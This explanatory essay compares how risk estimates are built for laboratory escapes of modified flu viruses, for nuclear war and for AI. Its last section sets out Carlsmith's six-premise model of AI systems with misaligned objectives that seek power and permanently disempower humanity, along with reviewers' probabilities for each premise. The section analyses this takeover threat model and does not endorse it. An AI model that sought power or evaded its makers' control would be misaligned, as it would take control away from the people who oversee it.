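Lipsitch and Inglesby worked per laboratory-year, meaning one laboratory operating for one year. They used US reports from 2004 to 2010 on "select agents", microbes and toxins under special regulation. The reports covered 2,044 laboratory-years and included four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Published models put the chance that an infection would spread widely at 5% to 60%. Multiplying gives

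0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

or roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

They also used records from a US government institute, which had three infections in 634,500 working hours, or about one per 100 years of full-time work. For a laboratory with ten full-time workers, that rate implies a risk about 50 times higher than the first rate does.

To calculate expected deaths, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of seven billion people and kill 1–60% of those infected. They gave the range as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. Multiplying the low inputs gives about 17 million, which fits their lowest estimate of expected deaths, 2,000 per laboratory-year. The 2 million therefore looks like an error.

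Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), began with the same select-agent reports. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the rate below one per 70,000 person-years, the total for everyone with access to the laboratories. Staff at Erasmus MC handle viruses through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, wear protective equipment and work in pairs when handling animals. He assumed that such precautions made infection at least ten times less likely. Vaccination would prevent 65% of the remaining infections, and antiviral drugs after an exposure would prevent 80% of the rest. For the ten people with access to his laboratory, this came to less than one infection in a million years.

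He also lowered the chance of spread. A vaccinated and treated worker should shed about a hundred times less virus. Quarantine should reduce the worker's contacts from about 100 to one at most, which he counted as another factor of 100. He halved the result because the viruses were adapted to ferrets and should spread less well among people. Together, these changes reduced the chance of spread from 5–60% to 0.00025–0.003%. The risk for the whole laboratory was then between 2.5 × 10⁻¹² and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, or at most one escape in 33 billion years.

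The table shows how much each of Fouchier's choices contributes to the gap.

| Input | Fouchier's choice | Factor by which it lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Infections counted | Fewer than one, instead of four | 4 |
| Size of laboratory | 10 people, instead of an average of 34 in the reports | 3.4 |
| Equipment, training and working in pairs | Assumed benefit | 10 |
| Vaccination | Prevents 65% of infections | 2.9 |
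| Antiviral drugs | Prevent 80% of the rest | 5 |
| Virus shed by an infected worker | Reduced by vaccine and drugs | 100 |
| Quarantine | Contacts fall from about 100 to one | 100 |
| Spread among people | Half as likely | 2 |
| All together | | about 40 million |

These are the two influenza estimates in the review by Beard and colleagues, who comment that "clarity does not imply objectivity". But the formula makes it easy to see where the estimates disagree. Three round numbers, one 10 and two 100s, account for a factor of 100,000 in the difference. Fouchier gave reasons for each number, but he wrote that the size of the first benefit was unknown, and nobody had measured how well the measures worked together in a laboratory like his.

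### Which laboratories to count

A *reference class is* the set of past events that an estimator treats as similar enough to a new one to estimate its frequency. Lipsitch and Inglesby used high-containment laboratories in general. Fouchier objected that virologists work differently from people who study bacteria and that each laboratory is unique. His objection is reasonable, since an airtight cabinet should protect a worker better than an open-fronted one. But a narrower class has fewer records, and a class containing only his own laboratory has almost none.

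In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby said they knew of no evidence that bacteriology laboratories have more accidents than virology laboratories. Fouchier had dropped the bacterial infections from his count but kept the years that laboratories spent working on bacteria. He had also treated zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years as proof that the rate was below 1 in 2,044. When there are no infections in *N* laboratory-years, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/*N*. Even if all 2,044 years had involved viruses, the limit would be 0.15%, hardly lower than the 0.2% he was trying to replace. Some of those years were spent on bacteria, so the limit is higher.

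Fouchier also pointed out that ten years of influenza transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. He later said that "just over a handful" of laboratories had worked on airborne bird flu. If that means six, they accumulated 60 laboratory-years over the decade. A rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year would then produce 0.12 infections on average, with an 89% chance of none, so the lack of recorded infections is only weak evidence for choosing between the two estimates.

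The records are also incomplete. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that their denominator included laboratories at other containment levels, because nobody had published separate totals, so the true rate at level 3 was probably higher. They listed infections from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom, and said that institutions commonly fail to report infections. Counting incidents rather than infections can exaggerate the danger. Virology Blog, which took Fouchier's side, cites his example of a computer crash, which a laboratory must record as an incident even though no microbe escapes.

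### Whether safeguards fail separately

Multiplying the reductions assumes that each safeguard still works as well when the others have failed. Lipsitch and Inglesby's best evidence against this assumption came from three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014. Workers sent material out of high-containment laboratories because they wrongly believed it was harmless or, in one case, that it contained no dangerous flu virus. A single mistake bypassed several precautions at once, because the people who received the material had no reason to use special cabinets, take drugs or go into quarantine.

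Multiplied together, the five safeguards in the table, from equipment to quarantine, reduce the estimated risk by a factor of about 1.4 million. But if one accident in 100 bypassed all five, they couldn't reduce the total risk by more than a factor of 100, however well they worked in the other 99. The gap between the two estimates would then fall from a factor of 40 million to less than 3,000. The 1 in 100 is an illustration, but Fouchier's figure holds only if the true share is far below one in a million. AI estimates have the same problem if they multiply steps that could fail together.

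Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued that Fouchier had counted some protections twice. Many workers in the original reports already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2% rate partly reflected those benefits. The one published simulation of an escape had also included control measures for detected infections, and much of the remaining danger came from infections that nobody noticed in time.

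They accepted that vaccines and drugs could make an infected worker less contagious, but from clinical studies they put the reduction at a factor of 5 to 8 instead of 100, and only with prompt detection and a virus that responded to treatment. They had no alternative value for the equipment and training, and left that to impartial assessors. They also cited the argument by Ord and colleagues about flawed safety calculations, and called Fouchier's estimate a prime candidate for correction on those grounds.

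### The estimator's own position

Fouchier knew the equipment and procedures at Erasmus MC better than his critics did, but he also ran the experiments that his estimate would help to restart. He disclosed his funding and a related patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a personal stake to direct the assessment, as in peer review. They weren't neutral either, because they had already argued for a moratorium, but they did not need permission to operate a laboratory.

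Lipsitch and Inglesby's sharpest complaint was about the ferret results. Fouchier had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but now argued that it would spread poorly among people. They suggested that the change was meant to lower the perceived risk. They added that if ferret results often fail to apply to people, the research is also less useful. If only a quarter of the strains are dangerous to humans, for example, the risk falls by a factor of four, but three in four warnings based on the research are false.

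In April 2015 Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, objected that Fouchier had estimated the risk from one laboratory when policy had to cover all of them. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, used the formula

E = 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿʸ

where *P* is the yearly chance of an infection reaching the community from one laboratory, *n* the number of laboratories and *y* the number of years. With 30 laboratories and ten years, Fouchier's one in a million gives 0.03%, and the 0.2% rate gives 45%. Klotz then assumed a 10% chance of a pandemic after an infection and 140 million deaths. Even with Fouchier's infection rate, the expected toll was 4,200.

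Fouchier answered that there were far fewer laboratories, and that a 10% chance of spread ignored his reasons for putting it near 1 in 100,000. With his number, the expected toll is less than one death. In the same letter, *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), he conceded to Lipsitch and Inglesby that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu viruses, and that safety measures could not stop somebody from deliberately removing a virus. He did not accept that the CDC incidents affected his calculation, because they had caused no infections. He gave no revised estimate.

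### The commissioned assessment and newer records

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to make an independent assessment. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* put the contract at $1.1 million. The final report appeared in 2016. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who helped write it, explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that the NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but so much data was missing that they could give only relative risks, which compare one kind of work with another.

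Human error was the largest source of risk in Ritterson and Casagrande's model. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found only one source that had measured human error in biological laboratories, and they borrowed most of their error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive system for recording laboratory accidents, and apparently nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories it had. Ritterson and Casagrande recommended a national database that would include near misses, like the one for aviation.

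Others still took absolute figures from Gryphon's work. Klotz used its numbers in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) to calculate a 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ chance of a pandemic from ten laboratories over ten years. Per laboratory-year, that is more than 500 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure and 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's highest. The missing accident data affect this estimate too, so falling between the other two does not make it more reliable.

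Later records have not settled the rate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (2019) describes past reporting to the NIH as sporadic and says that many incidents probably went unreported. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including laboratory-linked outbreaks of SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. These cases show that escapes happen, but calculating a rate would also require the total amount of laboratory work. The same paper cites a count of 14 laboratories working on modified bird flu viruses in 2017, which falls between Fouchier's handful and Klotz's 30. In January 2026, the US Government Accountability Office's *High Risk Research* was still calling for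 the health department to publish more about how it assesses such risks.

### From a pandemic to extinction

Neither Fouchier nor Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of extinction. Even the worst case in the 2014 paper, 1.4 billion deaths, would leave about four-fifths of humanity alive. Estimating the chance of extinction also requires the probability that a pandemic kills everyone, and there are no cases from which to measure it.

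Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, supplied a number for this step. From Gryphon's report they took a yearly chance of 0.002–0.1% that an accident in US research causes a pandemic. They doubled it to include deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction:

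0.00016 × 0.0001 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, and 0.008 × 0.0001 = 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year

Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", though they believe it errs on the low side. With the same assumption, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range becomes about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per laboratory-year, and Fouchier's becomes 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. A different guess for the last step would change both ranges by the same factor, so they would still differ by a factor of 40 million.

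## Nuclear war models built from near misses

Researchers can count laboratory infections, but no war between nuclear-armed countries has turned nuclear. The bombing of Japan in 1945 is a poor guide to the chance of such a war, because only one country had nuclear weapons then and nobody could retaliate with them. Analysts therefore look for events that might have led to nuclear war, such as crises and false alarms, and estimate how likely each was to escalate. Splitting an event into steps, estimating the probability of each and combining the results is called *decomposition*.

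### Hellman's chain

In 2008 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, published what he believed was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained the method to students. He considered only one route to war, a repeat of the 1962 crisis over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, write his chain as

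λ = λ(initiating event) × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

where λ is a yearly rate and each P is the probability of the next step, given that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Hellman's basis | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | Three such events in 50 years | 6% a year |
| It becomes a major crisis (P₁) | One of the three did | 1/3 |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon (P₂) | Odds given by people involved in 1962 | 10–50% |
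| The war becomes full-scale (P₃) | Hellman's judgement | 10–50% |

The three events were the placing of American missiles in Turkey, which led to the 1962 crisis, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American missile defence system in Eastern Europe. Multiplying the low and the high values gives

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, and 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005

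or 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Over a 78-year life, that is a risk between 1.5% and about one in three.

The product of the first two factors is just the observed rate of one crisis in 50 years, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. If Hellman had found five initiating events instead of three, the first factor would have risen to 10%, the second would have fallen to one in five, and their product would still be 2% a year. Baum and colleagues think he should have given ranges for these factors too, because the sample is so small. They are right that the sample size matters, because the usual 95% range for a rate based on one event in 50 years runs from about 0.05% to 11% a year.

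For the third factor, Hellman collected the views of people who had been in the White House. President Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman dropped the low estimates because the advisers lacked important facts. They did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and gave little thought to the possibility, later confirmed, that Soviet troops on the island had nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

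The fourth factor may not belong in the chain. Hellman thought Kennedy probably meant full-scale nuclear war, in which case Kennedy's odds already cover the last step. Hellman multiplied by another 10–50% anyway, "to avoid being seen as alarmist". In their review of extinction estimates, Beard and colleagues say he "openly cherry picks evidence" for this reason.

Leaving out the fourth factor would raise the range to 0.2–1% a year, while keeping it and accepting Bundy's 1% would lower the bottom of the range to 0.002%. Allowing for both possibilities would make the top of the range 500 times the bottom, instead of 25 times as in Hellman's estimate. Hellman calls his result a lower bound because wars can start in ways other than over Cuba, but that is true only if the factors he included are not too high.

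### Fault trees and false alarms

A chain follows one route to a disaster, whereas a *fault tree* starts from the disaster and works backwards through all the routes the analyst has thought of. The branches meet at gates. An AND gate passes a failure on only if every condition below it holds, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate passes a failure on if any one of the conditions holds, so for rare events the analyst adds their rates.

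*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) builds such a tree for a war that begins when American or Russian leaders believe a false alarm and launch what they think is a counterattack. In the American system, a warning from one kind of sensor starts a low-level conference among the staff on duty. If a second kind of sensor confirms it, they call a *threat assessment conference*. If the warning still looks convincing, they brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide. Barrett and colleagues assumed the Russian system works in much the same way.

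In calm times, the tree needs three things to happen together: a confirmed false alarm, a decision to pass it up to the leader, and a decision to launch. During a crisis there is another route, because a warning from a single sensor may be enough if nobody can explain it in time. A terrorist nuclear explosion that resembles an attack is a further possible cause. The total is

λ = Σ (yearly rate of each kind of alarm × probability of each further failure)

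Some inputs come from records, which show that the United States held 43 to 255 low-level conferences a year between 1977 and 1983. It held two threat assessment conferences a year in three of those years and none in the other four. For crises, Barrett and colleagues used Hellman's work. They set the most likely rate at 2% a year, with limits of 0 and 6%, and assumed that each crisis would last 13 to 30 days.

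The chance that a warning is still unexplained when the leader has to decide is

P(unexplained) = e^(−*w*/*y*)

where *w* is the time available and *y* the average time needed to explain a warning. If staff need two minutes on average and have ten, the chance is about 0.7%. If a missile appears to come from a submarine just off the coast, there may be almost no time, and the chance is close to 100%.

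For inputs with no recorded failures, Barrett and colleagues first treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the number of times the failure could have happened and did not. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). They knew of only one case in which a false alarm led a leader explicitly to consider an immediate nuclear response, when Russia detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Because that case ended without a launch, the average estimate that the next one would lead to a launch is one in three. That number comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, and someone who thinks leaders would nearly always wait could reasonably start with a much lower probability.

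Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing new values for the inputs on each run. Their preprint, which differs from the published version, gives these yearly probabilities:

| Assumption | Mean | Median | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02–7% |
| Leaders might launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001–5% |

Crises take up about 0.1% of the time in this model, yet they account for roughly half the risk under the first assumption. Under the second, they account for all of it, so doubling the rate of crises roughly doubles the estimated risk.

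Barrett and colleagues note that their median of 0.9% is close to Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year for deterrence failing from any cause. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because they took the rate of crises from Hellman and their figure covers only false alarms. They think his crisis rate is probably too high, since most of the record behind it comes from the Cold War.

They trust comparisons between policies more than the yearly figures. If both countries moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check a warning, and the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. An error in the rate of crises affects the figures before and after such a change similarly, so it distorts the comparison less. The comparison leaves out dangers the change might create, such as a surprise attack from submarines that the other side believes are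 far away.

### What a near miss shows

Baum and colleagues later extended the tree to 14 scenarios. Six begin with a deliberate first strike, which follows a crisis, a war that a nuclear-armed country is fighting, or a war in which it only backs another country. The other eight begin with a mistaken belief that a nuclear attack has started, either because of a false alarm or because a weapon has been set off by accident or by someone without authority to use it. Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far.

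Baum and colleagues declined to put probabilities on the tree because they would have had to judge how close each incident came to nuclear war, and experts disagree about that. They cite one study arguing that many incidents came quite close, and another, by Bruno Tertrais, arguing that none has since 1945.

Readings of a near miss can differ widely, as they do for the Soviet submarine B-59, which American ships forced to the surface near Cuba in October 1962. In one account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow its use. In another, Arkhipov calmed the captain down and the crew never came close to firing. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman considers a probability around 25% not unreasonable if the first account is correct, since one of the two officers wanted to use the weapon. If the second is correct,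 the probability was far lower. The model's input therefore depends on witnesses' memories, and further years of peace will not show which account is right.

Hellman defends using near misses with the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Before July 2000 it had never had a fatal accident. But its tyres failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. In the crash that July, a tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured and the fuel caught fire. The earlier tyre failures were a warning that a count of fatal accidents would have missed. Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge first, which he takes as evidence that heads is not so unlikely.

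The same incidents can also count in favour of the safeguards. The rule that Barrett and colleagues use for unseen failures counts every false alarm that staff recognise in time as a successful test of the procedure. In a simplified version of their model, suppose that one country had 0.86 confirmed false alarms a year for 37 years, or about 32 in all, and none reached its leader. The rule gives a probability of about 3% that the next one will, and so about 0.025 such failures a year. Halving the number of alarms hardly changes this yearly rate, because the safeguards have then passed fewer tests and the probability per alarm rises to nearly 6%. In the full model, too, reducing the number of alarms lowers the risk by less than one would expect.

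Whether a near miss should raise an estimate therefore depends on what the person believed beforehand. Someone who had assumed that crews would never consider firing without orders should worry more after reading about B-59. Someone who expected several such moments in a crisis, and thought each had a one-in-four chance of ending in a launch, should be somewhat reassured that none did. What stopped the incident also matters. A second sensor that correctly shows an empty sky will probably do so again, but the presence of a calm officer on one submarine may have been luck.

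Near misses are more informative in some fields than in others. Beard and colleagues describe a proposal by Gordon Woo, a specialist in catastrophe risk, to use asteroids' close passes to help estimate how often they hit the Earth. This works because geometry determines what share of close passes should be hits. Engineers could likewise have studied fires on other aircraft to learn how often leaking fuel ignites. There is no similar basis for estimating how often frightened officers fire. Hellman suggests using war games and failures of conventional deterrence, such as the start of the First World War, though people in a game know that no one will die.

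Bennett points out that secrecy leaves lists of near misses incomplete and biased, and he presumes that the true number of close calls is higher than the public one. He thinks a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the risk. However, some reported incidents were less dangerous than they sounded. Baum and colleagues mention a Soviet submarine sent to the Bay of Bengal during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. Later reports that it carried nuclear weapons seem to have come from a misunderstanding of the term "nuclear submarine", which refers to the engine.

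### Eighty years without a nuclear war

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does rule out the highest estimates. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of *N* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is the yearly probability of war. Setting this equal to 5% for 80 years gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%

This is the usual 95% upper limit, and it nearly equals the 3/*N* used for laboratory infections. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the warning systems had worked the same way for 37 years. They made the same calculation for that period and got 8%.

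| Yearly probability of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

The record of years without nuclear war makes an annual risk of 10% very hard to believe, but it provides little evidence about risks below about 3%. The record is only twice as likely if the risk is 0.1% a year as if it is 1%, so it should barely change the mind of anyone who holds either view. The risk has also varied a lot. Hellman thinks the worst month of 1962 probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. Because of the observer selection effect, the record may make the past look safer than it was.

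Hellman has since stopped relying on his chain for a first estimate. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020), written for a study that the US Congress had ordered, he gives a simpler argument. He argues that a risk of 10% a year is almost certainly too high, because it would leave less than one chance in 500 of surviving 60 years. A risk of 0.1% a year seems too low, because it implies that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. That leaves a risk of about 1% a year, by which he means roughly 0.3–3%.

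Hellman's case for excluding 10% is the stronger one because it rests on the years without war. Nothing in the record counts against 0.1%, which he excludes because he finds it hard to believe, given how many dangerous moments there have been. He adds that he has informally asked roughly 1,000 people and that the vast majority agreed with both limits, which shows that many people share his prior but isn't evidence for it.

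Hellman raised his estimate after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the earlier risk to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, those risks are about 1% and 17% a year. The chance of three years of war without a nuclear attack is 58% at the higher rate and 97% at the lower one, so several years without an attack would not refute the higher estimate.

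### What experts and superforecasters expect

Another approach is to ask many people for the final probability and let them decide how to reach it. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), they asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median specialist gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%.

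Spread evenly over 21 years, the specialists' estimate is about 0.24% a year and the superforecasters' about 0.05%. Both are within the range from Hellman's original chain and below his later 1%, which would imply about 19% over the same period. Eighty years without such a catastrophe cannot settle the disagreement between the two groups, because the chance of that record would be 82% at the specialists' rate and 96% at the superforecasters'.

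Specialists know more about arsenals and warning procedures, while superforecasters have a better record on questions that resolve within a year or two. Neither advantage clearly applies to an unprecedented event. The way a question is asked can also affect the estimates. To estimate the risk of nuclear terrorism, Barrett and colleagues used US senator Richard Lugar's survey of security experts, but suspected that its answer options had raised the experts' estimates.

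### From nuclear war to extinction

All these figures concern war or mass death, and most people who study nuclear war do not expect it to kill everyone. To get from one to the other, an estimator needs a further factor:

P(extinction) = P(nuclear war) × P(extinction | nuclear war)

Ord estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the coming century. If the risk of war is 1% a year, or 63% over a century, his estimate implies that about one nuclear war in 630 would cause such a catastrophe. If the risk of war is 0.02% a year, the bottom of Hellman's range, it implies about one in 20. Two people could therefore agree on Ord's estimate but disagree by a factor of about 30 on how likely a nuclear war would be to cause an existential catastrophe.

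*Nuclear winter* is the main way a nuclear war might kill people far from the fighting. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the Earth and ruin harvests, possibly for years. Barrett and colleagues say that a large war between the United States and Russia could lead to extinction. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, considers nuclear war a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one, while stressing that its consequences are highly uncertain.

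In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo (2024) tried to avoid the question of how a war would cause extinction by extrapolating from past wars. Grilo used estimates of the share of humanity that died in conflicts in each year from 1400 to 2000. The share was about 1% in the worst year, so any estimate for extinction has to extend the pattern to a share a hundred times larger.

He first fitted 111 types of statistical curve to the deadliest tenth of the years. The median curve gave a yearly extinction risk of zero, to the precision of the computer. The 95th percentile was about 5% a year, which would have left humanity almost no chance of surviving those six centuries. The curves were all fitted to the same 60 or so years, but their predictions differed because they had to extrapolate far beyond the data to reach extinction.

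Grilo then concentrated on one family, the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that deaths exceed a share *x* of the population is

P(deaths > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α

where *m* is a minimum and α sets how quickly larger disasters become rarer. For extinction, *x* is 1. Suppose one year in 600 kills more than 1% of humanity. If α is 1, each tenfold increase in deaths is ten times rarer, and the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 60,000. If α is 4, each tenfold increase is 10,000 times rarer, and the chance is 1 in 60 billion.

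The value of α depends on which years the analyst includes. With nearly half of them, Grilo's fit gives an annual extinction risk of about 0.012%, which matches an earlier estimate by Stephen Clare of 0.95% for the period from 2023 to 2099. With only the 32 deadliest years, the annual risk is 9 × 10⁻¹², more than ten million times lower. Grilo prefers the second figure because the curve drops steeply among the deadliest years, and extinction would be deadlier still. He considers 32 years a sufficient sample.

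Focusing on the worst years makes sense in principle, but the 32 years are not 32 independent wars. The highest values come from the first half of the seventeenth century, when the Thirty Years' War was fought. These values matter most for extinction, yet they are among the least certain because they depend on a correction for missing records. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, estimated what share of deaths the data capture and called his answer little better than a wild guess. For 1630, the correction multiplies the recorded deaths by nearly twelve. Without it, the worst years would be those of the two world wars.

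A larger objection is that past wars are weak evidence about nuclear winter. Most people who died in them were near the fighting or the hunger and disease that came with it, and no war in the data produced smoke that disrupted harvests around the world. Grilo replies that weapons improved greatly between 1400 and 2000 without producing a pattern that points to extinction, and that only extraordinary evidence should raise the estimate by so many orders of magnitude. But the data contain only two nuclear explosions in war, too few to show what thousands would do.

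His own estimate for nuclear war, which does consider how such a war might unfold, is 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, about 9,000 times lower than the 5 in a million he takes Ord to have assumed. The gap is much wider than the one between the specialists and the superforecasters on nuclear catastrophe, and most of it probably comes from the last factor, for which there are no near misses to count.

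## An AI risk estimate made by multiplying six judgements

Hellman's chain for nuclear war began with crises that he could count. No such record exists for any step in a chain that ends with AI systems taking control from humanity, so somebody has to judge each probability. Joseph Carlsmith set out a chain of six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, and estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He published his probability for every step, and more than thirty other people have since given their own for the same steps. Comparing their answers shows where estimates of AI risk diverge.

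### The six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand the world well enough to represent how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith worries that such systems would often have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. He calls a system misaligned if faults in its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways its makers did not intend.

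| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| *Timelines*: by 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| *Incentives*: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| *Alignment*: aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| *Damage*: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
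| *Disempowerment*: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| *Catastrophe*: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The timelines figure comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on his colleagues' research, and he invites readers to replace it. For incentives, he reserves 20% for the possibility that collections of narrow systems, none of them planning strategically, will do most of the work. He found alignment harder to estimate. Developers select AI systems by how well the systems perform on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, which makes hidden faults likely. But testing should expose many of these faults, and regulation and liability should discourage companies from taking risks. He puts disempowerment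 at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from everyone on Earth losing control.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction, and his last premise is a judgement about how bad a permanent loss of power would be. Estimating the probability of extinction would mean replacing that premise with the chance that everyone dies if humanity loses power, which he does not estimate. If that chance were 50%, for example, his 5% would become about 2.6%. His figure also excludes the risk from people who misuse AI systems that remain under their control, so it does not cover the total risk from AI.

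Carlsmith calls the result "highly-unstable". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. He notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% but did not publish new values for the premises, so readers cannot tell which ones changed.

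### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and supply their own probabilities. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects twelve of the reviews. Open Philanthropy also paid for a later exercise, covered in the same paper, in which the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. They first answered alone, then argued on a shared platform and made their final updates in May 2023.

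The last column gives the overall probability each person stated, which may differ from the product of the steps. A dash means the person gave no usable number.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
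| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
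| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | – | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | – | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of nearly four million, mostly because of two of Thorstad's answers. He gives 0.1% to the premise about alignment's difficulty and 0.5% to the one about permanent disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would have been 0.7%, close to Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's.

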